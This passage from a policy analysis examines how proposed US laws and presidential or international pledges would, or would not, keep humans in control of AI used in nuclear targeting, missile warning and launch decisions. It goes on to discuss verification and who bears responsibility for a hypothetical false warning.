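Under a more worrying provision, nothing in the section may be construed as preventing the rapid development and deployment of AI-based military capabilities "in a national security crisis", a conflict or a war. Those are the only times anyone would be likely to use the launcher. The section is also meant to be "temporary in nature" until the technology matures, but it doesn't specify who decides when that has happened. Congress should exempt the nuclear clause from both provisions.

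Whether the 2023 bill would bar an AI target picker depends on whether the officer who checks its list has meaningful control. If the officer has ten minutes to check 50 targets, each gets 12 seconds. The Defense Department could point to the officer's signature on the list as evidence of control, and critics could reply that nobody can check a nuclear target in 12 seconds.

Gillibrand's bill is the only one of the four texts aimed directly at this system. But the department could argue that the software only recommends targets and the officer selects them. The bill's wording partly supports this argument, because it uses "selection of targets" for nuclear weapons but "target recommendation" for other lethal operations. A ban on AI that "selects or recommends" nuclear targets would be clearer.

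The Senate clause would allow software that picks nuclear targets, because a person would still decide whether to launch. The Arms Control Association points out that the committee left out Gillibrand's proposed ban on nuclear targeting. The rest of section 1647 would probably still require the software to be tested and reviewed, because the software supports a human decision to attack.

The Senate clause probably doesn't cover the warning tool, although someone could argue that the department has used AI "for the decision" if the president launches because of the tool's message. The section excludes AI that isn't part of lethal targeting, and Bloomberg Law also read the clause more narrowly, as essentially a ban on using AI to launch. The 2023 bill wouldn't cover the tool either, because the tool isn't a weapon.

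Gillibrand's bill might regulate an AI tool for missile warning. Her office's press release lists nuclear command and control among the systems that would need senior approval, but the bill's mandatory list covers only target selection and launch. The secretary would therefore have to add missile warning. The grounds for adding a category include a risk of "strategic surprise", which fits a false alarm well. If the secretary did add it, the tool would need realistic tests, logs, monitoring and a named person answerable for it. That person would need enough information to understand the tool's important outputs, "to the extent technically feasible".

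| Text | Automatic launcher | Target picker | Warning tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 bill | Bans its use | Allows it if human control is meaningful | Doesn't cover it |
| Section 1638 | No ban | No ban | No ban |
| Gillibrand's bill | Bans it | Probably bans it | Regulates it if the secretary chooses |
| Senate committee clause | Almost certainly bans its use | Allows it, probably with tests and review | Doesn't cover it |

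The texts are therefore strictest about the system the department is least likely to build. The warning tool is much closer to what the military might buy, but none of the four texts would ban it or guarantee that anyone tests it.

The department's 2022 policy goes further in this respect. As quoted by TechYes, the department promised human involvement in every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and advice. If Congress copied that sentence into law, the law would cover more of the danger than the Senate clause does, although someone would still have to define which actions are critical.

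### How anyone would find a breach

A ban on using the automatic launcher has a serious practical flaw, because the military could keep the machine switched off in a bunker for 20 years without breaking the rule. The first clear violation might come during a nuclear war, too late for a congressional inquiry to prevent the launch.

The 2023 bill's funding ban has a similar problem. It would have denied money for a launch, but firing a missile that the military already owns costs very little. Congress would have much more influence if it denied money to develop, buy, install or connect the launcher. Contracts and software records would then provide evidence years before anyone could use the launcher.

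The Senate committee's incident repository might reveal some failures during exercises. But people have to recognize a failure before they can report it, and a banned system that works perfectly would produce no incidents. The required annual report on how the department carries out section 1647 would be more useful if Congress specified its contents, because the current text would let the secretary submit a single page stating that there are no problems.

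Gillibrand's bill would provide an outside source of information by requiring companies that supply the most advanced models to report security breaches within 72 hours and concerning model behavior within seven days. The department would then have seven days to tell the Armed Services committees. However, a company may not know that a classified nuclear system uses its model, and the reports would cover faults in the model more than forbidden uses of it.

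Inspections would be more reliable. Suppose nuclear command and control consisted of 250 systems, five of which contained undeclared AI. Inspectors who examined 50 systems at random would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one. They would have to examine about 112 for a 95 percent chance. Congress could give this job to cleared staff at GAO and require the department to let them examine the software and its data connections.

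The other weakness is that none of the four texts appears to create a specific penalty for an official who breaks the nuclear rule. Breaking a funding ban could also violate the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not made available. Officials can be disciplined for violating the Act, and a knowing and willful violation is a crime, although it is almost never prosecuted. Enforcing a direct ban like the Senate's would depend more on hearings, budget cuts and officers' willingness to refuse unlawful orders.

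### The missile defense precedent

Congress has already passed a law on who may decide to fire one type of weapon, missile defenses that destroy their targets by force. Toh (2025) explains in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* that Section 1654 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act bars the secretary from buying interception by these defenses as a subscription service. The section also makes the decision to engage an "inherently governmental function", which only federal employees or members of the armed forces may perform. This function covers "targeting, launch authorization, and engagement of airborne or spaceborne threats".

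Toh interprets the section as a response to SpaceX and other companies that wanted to own parts of the Golden Dome missile shield and charge the government to use them. The main worry was that a contractor could restrict or shut off a vital defense, and AI was not the obvious target.

The section is still a helpful precedent because it reserves a launch decision for a category of people and includes targeting in that decision. The Senate's nuclear clause doesn't mention targeting, so someone who wants to broaden it can point to language Congress has already accepted for interceptors.

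Section 1654 is an imperfect model for a nuclear AI law because it separates the government from its contractors, whereas a nuclear AI law would need to separate people from machines. Software is neither a federal employee nor a soldier, so read literally, the section might forbid any interception without a human decision. That would be a problem for defenses that must react in seconds, and the department will probably argue that an officer makes the decision by switching the system on. If lawyers accept that argument for interceptors, someone could make it for the automatic launcher. A nuclear statute should therefore require a human decision after the warning of an attack and immediately before the launch.

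### Whether Congress may forbid a method of launch

The constitutional dispute is about whether a ban regulates the armed forces, which Congress may do, or takes over their command, which belongs to the president.

Supporters of a ban can cite *Little v. Barreme* (1804). Congress had authorized the navy to seize certain American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's orders also covered ships coming from those ports, and Captain Little seized one. The Supreme Court made Little pay damages because the president's orders could not authorize a seizure that the statute did not allow. The case is good evidence that Congress can limit how the military carries out even a hostile operation.

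They can also cite *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in an influential separate opinion that presidential power is "at its lowest ebb" when a president acts against the will of Congress. He also thought Congress's power to make rules for the armed forces could affect command itself "to some unknown extent". In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the court said that the president may not disregard limits that Congress imposes through a proper use of its own war powers.

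Opponents can answer that banning a method of launch is not a proper use of those powers. In *Fleming v. Page* (1850), the court said the president could employ the forces in the manner he considers most effective against the enemy. Chief Justice Salmon Chase, in a separate opinion in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), accepted that Congress has broad powers over war but said they do not extend to interference with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". Few acts of command are clearer than ordering a nuclear strike. The president can also sometimes prevail over a statute, as in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), where the court struck down a passport law because it intruded on the president's power to recognize foreign governments.

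Legal scholars are also divided. In a 2008 study in the *Harvard Law Review*, David Barron and Martin Lederman found little early historical support for the idea that Congress can't regulate the conduct of a war. John Yoo, a former Justice Department lawyer, has long argued that the proper way for Congress to check how a president wages war is through its control of funding. In his view, refusing to fund the automatic launcher would be much safer legally than a direct order not to use it. But Congress's power over funding has limits. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a spending provision that cut off the pay of three named officials, because it amounted to punishment without trial.

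Congress's case for a legal limit seems strongest for the automatic launcher, which fires without an order. Such a machine takes the decision away from the commander in chief, so a ban would arguably protect the president's authority. A president could reply that turning on the machine is itself a command, given in advance. Even then, Congress could refuse to fund the machine, as it can with a bomber.

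Congress already makes detailed rules for nuclear forces. Current law prohibits reducing the number of deployed land-based missiles below 400 or lowering their alert level, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. If Congress can require missiles to be ready to fire, it is hard to explain why Congress can't regulate the equipment that fires them. An opponent could still argue that rules about readiness in peacetime are different from rules about choices made during an attack.

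A ban on AI advice to the president would be much harder to defend. The president generally chooses whom to consult, and a law against reading a computer's summary would interfere with the president's own deliberations. Congress has a stronger case for regulating what the department supplies. Without telling the president what to read or believe, it could prohibit the department from connecting an untested warning tool to the president's emergency conference.

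A court might never settle the question. Someone would need a concrete injury to sue, and nobody is likely to get a hearing in the minutes before a launch. Lawyers in the executive branch would therefore be the first to interpret the law, and might be the only ones. The law would most clearly affect people who work before a crisis, such as the engineer who designs the system, the official who signs the contract, and the officer who learns in training which instructions are lawful.

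### Objections to a ban

A new defense secretary or president could drop the Pentagon policy that requires a human in the loop, which is a reason to put the requirement into law. TechYes questioned whether the 2023 bill would ban something nobody planned to build, since the policy already existed. The objection is fair, but such a ban would do little harm. The greater danger is that members might pass it, announce that humans control nuclear weapons, and lose interest in the software the Pentagon does want.

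Slotkin's office gives a different reason to legislate early. Its summary says militaries should identify decisions that must stay with humans "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". On this view, the ban doesn't depend on AI making mistakes, so better AI would be no reason to lift it. The Senate committee's section is explicitly temporary, which implies that better AI could be a reason to lift its limits. Congress should choose between these positions for nuclear launch, because the committee's wording makes it easy for a future official to declare the technology mature.

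Submarines at sea already deter a first strike on the country's leaders, and plans for replacing a dead president don't require AI. Some defenders of automation still worry that a ban on automatic retaliation would weaken deterrence by making such a strike more tempting. The committee evidently saw no conflict between its clause and a strong deterrent, since the same bill authorizes two new types of theater-range nuclear weapons.

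The deterrence objection is stronger against a ban on AI targeting. Mobile missile launchers can move faster than planners can revise a target list by hand. Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) describes engineers who expect military targeting systems in general to go from 400 targets to 5,000, a rate they admit is "beyond human scope". A nuclear plan needs far fewer targets and a mistake would be far worse, so slower human selection is easier to justify, though it would still be a military disadvantage.

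A targeting ban could also cover more software than Congress intends. Gillibrand's bill uses an existing legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set. Ordinary planning software that matches weapons to targets might fit that definition, even if the military has used it for decades. The department would then have to stop using a familiar tool or argue that it isn't AI. Congress could avoid this by asking for a list of existing nuclear planning software before it writes the definition.

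The most serious objection to a launch ban is that it doesn't address the real risk. A president who receives a false warning reported with high confidence can order a disastrous strike while complying with the Senate clause. The closest the committee's bill comes to addressing this problem is section 1653, which would require exercises that assess automation bias and whether commanders can question a system's output. But that requirement applies to weapon systems with AI functions, and the department could say that a warning display isn't one.

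Supporters can reasonably reply that a law can be worth passing without solving every problem. A launch ban and a rule on warning can go in the same bill, but they need different wording, because banning all AI from missile warning would also ban software that spots false alarms. Congress could instead deny funds to connect any AI warning or advice tool to nuclear command until independent testers had tried it with false data and crews had shown that they could still reach the right answer. The department could keep using tools that passed, and Congress wouldn't have to decide what a president may read.

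## Securing commitments from national leaders

Without a statutory ban, the promise that a human will decide on a nuclear launch rests mainly on presidents' statements. A president can quickly make such a promise and ask foreign leaders to match it, which Congress can't do by passing a law.

### What presidents have promised alone

The Biden administration made the broadest American promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of its nuclear policy. It pledged to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions, including missile warning.

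In October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. An accompanying framework barred national security agencies from several uses of AI, including removing the human from actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This strengthened the promise made in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, because the review only described policy, while the framework gave agencies a direct instruction.

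The nuclear restriction lapsed in June 2026, when NSPM-11 rescinded Biden's memorandum and its guidance. A classified order may have replaced the restriction, but the public has no way to know.

The status of the 2022 sentence is less clear. The Trump administration doesn't appear to have withdrawn it, but it belongs to a previous president's strategy, and officials could leave it out of the next one without announcing a change. Section 1638, Congress's declaration of policy, has the firmest status of the surviving texts. A committee could resolve much of this uncertainty by asking the defense secretary in writing whether the 2022 sentence, including the word "informing", is still policy. The answer wouldn't need to be classified.

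### What other nuclear powers have said

In a 2022 paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. Getting other countries to make the same promise proved difficult. An early version of the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI contained similar language, but the final version did not. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make a matching statement.

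That November, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments reported the statement. It is narrower than the 2022 promise because it covers only the decision. A Chinese or American program that gave the president a confident but false account of an attack would be consistent with it.

Russia has not joined either statement. It inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand, which was designed to pass on a launch order if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, Perimeter is not fully automatic, because officers in a bunker still have to take the last step. But Russia keeps the details secret, and a pledge covering every action that informs or executes a launch might require it to explain how the system works.

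India and Pakistan have rules about who may order a nuclear strike, but these are not pledges about AI. India's published doctrine of 2003 reserves the decision to retaliate for civilian political leaders, acting through its Nuclear Command Authority. Pakistan has a National Command Authority of civilian and military leaders. Both arrangements assume that people will decide, but neither restricts the software they would use to learn what is happening. This gap matters because either country's missiles could reach the other within minutes.

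In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The vote in its disarmament committee was about 115 to 8, with about 44 abstentions, and the vote in the full assembly the following month was similar. The United States and Russia voted against the resolution.

Resolutions like this are recommendations, so the vote created no duty. It is also weak evidence that the opponents want machines to launch missiles. A government can favor human control over launches and still refuse to let other countries comment on how it builds its warning software, much of which it would never discuss at the United Nations. But the large majority can achieve little by itself, since the two countries with most of the world's nuclear weapons rejected the text.

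### The September 2026 letter and what followed

On 15 September 2026, about a week before Xi was due in Washington, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey wrote to Trump. They asked him to get a commitment directly from Xi that humans would keep control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. "AI should never launch a nuclear weapon by itself," they wrote, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026).

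The lawmakers based the American position on section 1638, which they had written, and told Trump that the United States "already requires" AI not to compromise nuclear safeguards or the human in the loop. That overstates the section, which describes only what "should" happen. A Chinese negotiator could fairly point out that the United States was asking China for a promise that American law doesn't enforce.

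Other members wanted broader talks. *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026) came out three days after the letter. Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked for a formal agreement on developing, testing and using the most advanced models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. During the visit, the bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus (2026) called for coordination on testing and incident reporting.

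The summit came closest to meeting the last of these requests. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. They also created a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. The reported results did not include the nuclear pledge Lieu and Markey had asked for.

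The purpose of the US-China incident channel is unclear because the White House did not define an "incident" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. This could cover a model breaking into a power company, a false missile warning, or both.

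Trump and Xi met again in November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, 2026) also quotes him as saying that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

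Bessent described the agreement in two ways. Both cover a nuclear launch, which is a major military operation, so this may be the commitment the lawmakers wanted. If humans must be involved in *any* military decision, the agreement also covers a drone's choice to target a single truck, which Directive 3000.09 would let the drone make. If it covers only *major* operations, most autonomous weapons are unaffected. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi had used, because someone who only switched on an automatic launcher would have been involved.

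*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. Congress should also want to see how China describes the agreement, because the two sides' accounts have differed before. After a May summit in Beijing, Trump spoke of a "very good understanding" on the concept of denuclearization. China's foreign minister did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

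On 19 November Trump and Xi also issued a declaration with Vladimir Putin. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Neither passage mentions AI. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

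The leaders announced no arms control talks. China has long refused to negotiate three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. A pledge on human control avoids that objection because it wouldn't limit warhead numbers. The promised dialogue would be a natural place to ask Russia for such a pledge.

| Commitment | What it requires of humans | Covers missile warning? | Status |
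|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | A human in the loop for informing and executing the decision | Yes | Apparently not withdrawn |
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | Control and involvement in the same actions | Yes | A political promise by each government |
| US framework on AI, 2024 | A human in the loop for the same actions | Yes | Rescinded in June 2026 |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | No | A political promise |
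| Trump and Xi, 2026, as Bessent described it | Involvement in major military operations | Probably not | Unexplained by either government |

### Statement, agreement or treaty

A leader who wants to promise human control has four main forms to choose from.

| Form | Speed | Binding force | Under a successor | Role of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral statement | Days | None abroad, though the president can order agencies to obey it | A new president can drop it silently | None |
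| Joint statement | Weeks or months | Political only | Either side can disown it | Sometimes entitled to the text |
| Executive agreement | Usually months | Binding under international law | Stays in force until a president withdraws | Must receive the text, and controls any money needed |
| Treaty | Often more than a year | Binding under international law | Stays in force, but presidents have withdrawn alone | Two-thirds of voting senators must consent |

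Although not legally binding, a unilateral statement can prompt a rival to reciprocate. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and from ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two countries took thousands of weapons out of service without a treaty, although neither could check everything the other did, and American officials later accused Russia of not fully carrying out its commitments. A president could make a similar offer on AI by restoring the 2024 prohibition and inviting Xi and Putin to publish their own.

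Joint statements are harder to disown quietly because another government has a copy. They also require the two sides to agree on wording, and the 2026 pledge apparently still has no agreed wording.

An executive agreement is binding but doesn't go to the Senate for consent. The United States and the Soviet Union signed one in 1972 to prevent collisions and dangerous maneuvers between their ships and aircraft at sea, and it outlasted the Soviet Union. A president can't always choose this form, because the Arms Control and Disarmament Act requires a treaty or a law for any obligation to reduce or limit American forces "in a militarily significant manner." A rule that a person must decide on a launch would probably fall outside this requirement, since it removes no weapons. But a senator who disliked the agreement could argue that giving up automatic retaliation is a significant limit.

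Treaties take the longest to secure. New START, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took about a year to negotiate. It was signed in April 2010 and took effect the following February, after the Senate approved it 71–26. Supporters of an AI treaty would need up to 67 Senate votes. Even with the Senate's consent, the treaty might not survive. Presidents withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 without a Senate vote.

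The difference between a treaty and an executive agreement is smaller than it looks, at least for a promise that no one can verify. It would make more sense to get a clear joint statement first and save the effort of negotiating a binding agreement for practical duties, such as notifying the other side of an accident.

Members of Congress can get involved even without a formal agreement. The Case-Zablocki Act requires the State Department to send Congress the text of international agreements, and a 2022 amendment added important non-binding ones. The chair or ranking member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee or the House Foreign Affairs Committee can bring a non-binding document under the rule by writing to the secretary of state. The Trump-Xi pledge would be a good candidate if a written version exists. Documents that the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies sign under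 their own authority are exempt, so the rule might not cover a pledge between the two militaries.

Republicans also lost control of Congress in November, The Korea Times noted. From January, members who share Lieu and Markey's concerns can call hearings on what the administration obtained and ask whether the exchange due by November took place.

### Why human control is hard to verify

Arms inspectors have traditionally counted large objects. Under New START, each country could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, and satellites could watch silos and submarine ports between visits. Inspectors would have nothing comparable to count for an automated launch program. It could run on the same computers as a program that waits for an officer's command, and the two would look identical from outside the bunker.

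Inspectors who got into the bunker would still have three problems:

- **Secrecy.** No nuclear state will show a rival its launch software, because the rival might find a way to disable it.
- **Change.** Technicians could install a different version an hour after the inspectors left.
- **Practice.** The software might require an officer's approval, but the code wouldn't show whether officers spend ten minutes on the decision or press the button by habit.

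Cryptography partly helps with the second problem. A government could give its rival a digital fingerprint of its software, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program. If the two sides examined the program together after an accident, a matching fingerprint would prove that nobody had changed it since the government shared the fingerprint, but not that the missiles were running that program.

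A narrower pledge is not necessarily easier to check. The Biden-Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which outsiders cannot observe, whereas each side can observe some parts of a rival's warning network, such as its radars and satellites.

### Exchanges, standards and notifications

Full verification is not possible, but governments could make dangerous misunderstandings less likely. The simplest step is to explain their doctrines to each other. American officials could describe which steps toward a launch require a person and ask their Chinese and Russian counterparts to do the same. These accounts could also cover what happens if the leaders are dead and whether the officers who judge a warning can see the raw sensor data. Officials could lie, but they would have to keep a false account consistent with exercises, budgets and intercepted communications for years.

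The two sides could also agree on what counts as failure in a warning system. They could, for example, reject software that presents a training file as a real attack, as NORAD's computers did in 1979, or software in which one fault makes two sensors report the same false missile. Each country would test its own software in private and tell the other only that it had done so. Both have good reason to take this seriously, because a false alarm in either the American or the Chinese system could endanger both countries.

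Notification agreements have a long record. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to tell each other about accidents that could set off a nuclear weapon, and in 1988 to give notice of long-range missile tests. In 1987 they agreed to set up centers in both capitals to handle such messages. By comparison, the dialogue promised in Shenzhen has no date, venue or agenda, according to *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026).

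The message also has to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket after telling Russia in advance, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible submarine-launched missile, and the alert went up to President Boris Yeltsin. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, and its government took two days to acknowledge the mistake. The two countries had agreements on nuclear accidents and on ballistic missile tests, but neither clearly covered a conventional cruise missile launched by mistake.

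The new US-China channel could have the same problem if nobody defines what counts as an incident. A workable definition might include any false warning that software helped cause and that led a country to raise its nuclear readiness. The June 1980 alarm, when bomber crews started their engines, would have qualified. Each side would still hesitate to report a case, since doing so would reveal a weakness in its own system. Governments could limit the harm by reporting only when the alarm occurred, that it was false, and that forces had returned to normal.

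A channel also works only if someone answers it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The department could test the new channel every week and report missed calls to the Armed Services committees.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has warned that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. None of these steps would give a foreign government or an international body power over American software, so the administration could adopt them without changing that position.

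### Whether a promise nobody can check is worth having

A rival learns little from a pledge it cannot verify. Suppose American analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that a country has secretly built an automatic launcher. A country without one would always sign a pledge of human control. A country with one would probably sign too, say 90 percent of the time, because lying carries little risk. If the country signs, the chance that it has a launcher falls only from 10 percent to about 9 percent.

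If doctrine talks or intelligence would expose half of the liars, and the country signs and nothing suspicious turns up, the chance that it has a launcher falls to about 5 percent. The numbers are invented, but in this example most of the reassurance comes from the checking. Asking is still worthwhile, because here only a country with a launcher would refuse. Real governments also refuse for other reasons, such as dislike of the negotiator or a general habit of secrecy.

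Supporters of pledges argue that a promise can change what a government does as well as what its rivals believe. A Chinese engineer who thinks an automatic launcher is a bad idea can quote Xi, and an American program manager can cite the president when refusing a contractor's proposal. Preparing a joint statement also makes each government decide what its policy is, which some may never have done for AI. These effects don't depend on inspectors and take almost no money or effort to produce.

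Critics of such commitments can cite many past examples. In 1972 governments agreed to ban biological weapons in a treaty with no inspection system, and the Soviet Union then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. In 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that their countries would stop aiming missiles at each other. No one could verify this, and crews could have restored the old targets within minutes, but politicians told voters for years that no Russian missiles were pointed at their children.

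Croucher cites a more recent example from January 2022, when the leaders of the five permanent members of the Security Council declared that nuclear war must never be fought. Fifty-two days later Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use. The invasion didn't strictly break the declaration, which was about nuclear war, but the declaration clearly didn't stop Putin from using the fear of nuclear war. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the latest repetition "positive" but told Reuters that much more than rhetoric was needed.

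False reassurance would do the most damage if it changed how a country prepared. A president who believed China had kept AI out of its launch decisions might stop asking about AI in its warning system, where a mistake is more likely. Members of Congress might decide that a summit had settled the matter and the United States no longer needed its own law.

On balance, the pledges are worth seeking, because a government gives up little by asking and a refusal can be informative. But no government should relax its own safeguards because a rival has made a pledge. The best use of the Trump-Xi pledge would be to get the words published in both languages, ask whether they cover missile warning, and then ask the Defense Department which of its own systems would have to change. If none would, the pledge has not yet made anyone safer, even if it is sincere.

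## Assigning responsibility for nuclear decisions that involve AI

A pledge that a human will decide on a nuclear launch establishes who may decide, but not who must explain the decision afterwards or who is at fault if it was wrong. People use "responsible" for all three, so an official can accept responsibility in one sense and escape it in the others.

Authority is the power to make a choice. The president has authority over nuclear use, and the defense secretary has authority over the warning software the department deploys. Accountability is the duty to answer to someone who can ask questions and impose penalties. A general answers to the secretary, who answers to the president and Congress. Blame is a moral judgment on what people did, given what they knew and what else they could have done.

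Accountability, blame and authority over launches often fall on different people. A new defense secretary has to answer for software that a predecessor approved, without being to blame for it. An engineer who hid a fault in that software may be seriously to blame, but has no authority over launches and may never face a hearing.

### A false warning

Suppose the department buys an AI tool that combines satellite and radar data into a single report for the president. The tool reports, with 97 percent confidence, that 200 missiles are heading for the United States. The president has eight minutes to decide. Advisers repeat the figure, and the president orders a nuclear strike on the apparent attacker.

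There were no missiles. The satellite half of the tool had misclassified sunlight on high clouds as missiles, much as a Soviet warning system did in 1983. The radar half used the satellite report to select where to search, and it classified faint noise there as missiles. The 97 percent figure was also misleading because it did not account for how rare real attacks are.

Several people had made choices that led to this night:

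- The supplier linked the two halves because this improved the tool's scores on ordinary days. It disclosed the link in an appendix.
- Testers found that the halves could fail together. They recommended that crews keep the direct sensor displays.
- The defense secretary approved the tool anyway to meet a deadline. The testers' warning was on the second page of the memo.
- The commander of Strategic Command removed the direct displays from the emergency conference to save time. Crews then accepted the tool's report in 19 of 20 drills with planted false alarms, and the commander changed nothing.
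- Members of Congress received the test report and funded the tool for another year without asking about it.

Nobody wanted a war, and perhaps nobody broke a law.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson calls this difficulty the problem of many hands: so many people contribute to what a large organization does that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, he rejected the usual solutions of holding either the person at the top or the whole group responsible. Holding the leader responsible can become a ritual, because political leaders who "take responsibility" typically suffer few consequences, and the announcement often cuts short the search for other people responsible (Thompson, *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, 2014). Holding the whole group responsible treats everyone as equally guilty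 or equally excused, so the testers who found the fault would be judged the same as the secretary who ignored it.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, would judge individuals instead. People are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. It is hard to decide which excuses to accept, and Thompson is strict about three that officials often use.

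The secretary can't escape responsibility for approving the tool by saying that any other secretary would have approved it. If that excuse were valid, it would also excuse the other secretary, and nobody could be responsible for a decision that several people were willing to make.

Ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Officials who didn't foresee the exact mistake are still responsible if they should have expected mistakes of that kind. The drills had given the commander good reason to expect them, so the commander could not be excused on the grounds that nobody could have predicted the clouds.

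Finally, the president might claim to have had no choice. Officials who say this usually mean that they disliked all their options. Waiting would have risked the serious loss of the country's land-based missiles, but the president could still have chosen it because submarines at sea would have survived a real attack.

| Person | Authority | Knowledge | Ability to act otherwise | Must answer to | Blame |
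|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | Could order or withhold the strike | Heard "97 percent", but not the testers' warning | Could wait, at a cost | Congress and voters | Moderate |
| Secretary | Approved fielding | Had the warning in writing | Could miss the deadline or require the direct displays | President and Congress | Heavy |
| Commander | Set the crews' procedures | Knew the drill results | Could restore the displays in days | Secretary and president | Heavy |
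| Testers | Could report, but not block | Found the fault | Could have made the warning more prominent | Their director and Congress | Light |
| Supplier | Controlled the design | Knew about the link | Could separate the halves or warn more clearly | The department, and possibly a court | Moderate |
| Legislators | Controlled the money | Had the report, but didn't use it | Could ask questions or withhold funds | Voters | Light for most, heavier for committee leaders |

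The president's share of the blame is the most debatable. Having only eight minutes is a good excuse for misunderstanding a statistic, but the president had years to ask how the tool could fail and to order that no single program's report be enough to justify a strike. A president who had skipped the briefings would deserve more blame than one whose staff had hidden the problem.

The people with the most power don't always face the strictest penalties. An officer can be court-martialed for dereliction of duty. The president could be impeached but probably not prosecuted, since the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. United States* (2024) that presidents have absolute immunity when they use their core constitutional powers. Members of Congress can't be sued for their votes. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a supplier can often avoid liability for a faulty design that the government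 approved, but only if it warned the government about dangers it knew of. It is unclear whether a line in an appendix would count as a warning.

Most of these penalties also depend on courts, committees and elections still functioning after a nuclear exchange. That is a good reason to hold people accountable when they approve the tool, and again after every serious drill.

Even if a court or committee could punish everyone in the table, the penalties would seem tiny next to the harm. Thompson accepts that the damage an organization does can exceed the combined fault of its members. He proposes appointing people in advance to find and fix weaknesses in the organization, so that they can be blamed if they don't. They need to be independent and to know the subject well, which is difficult because experts often come from the organization they oversee.

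Thompson draws a lesson from the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, where one federal agency had to both promote drilling and regulate its safety. The government later split the agency. The Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, who both oversees tests and runs the Barrier Removal Board, has a similar conflict. By Thompson's reasoning, Congress should give these jobs to different people.

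An inquiry into a false warning should also name individuals. Thompson criticizes the commission on the September 11 attacks for deliberately avoiding this, because it left reformers with little idea of which jobs to redesign. A finding that "crews placed too much trust in the tool" is similarly unhelpful unless the inquiry establishes who removed the displays and why.

### Whether AI leaves nobody responsible

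Thompson's approach assumes that people made the important choices. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, argues that a sufficiently autonomous weapon would make this assumption false and leave no one responsible when someone should be.

The philosopher imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong people. They also couldn't predict everything it would learn, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The more the aircraft chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the commanding officer who sent it into battle. Armies hold officers responsible for artillery shells that land in the wrong place, but shells don't choose their targets. The aircraft can't be held responsible either, because it can't suffer and so can't be punished.

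Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. One reason for this requirement is that relatives are entitled to know who killed a person and why. In Sparrow's view, killing enemies when no one can be held responsible treats them like vermin.

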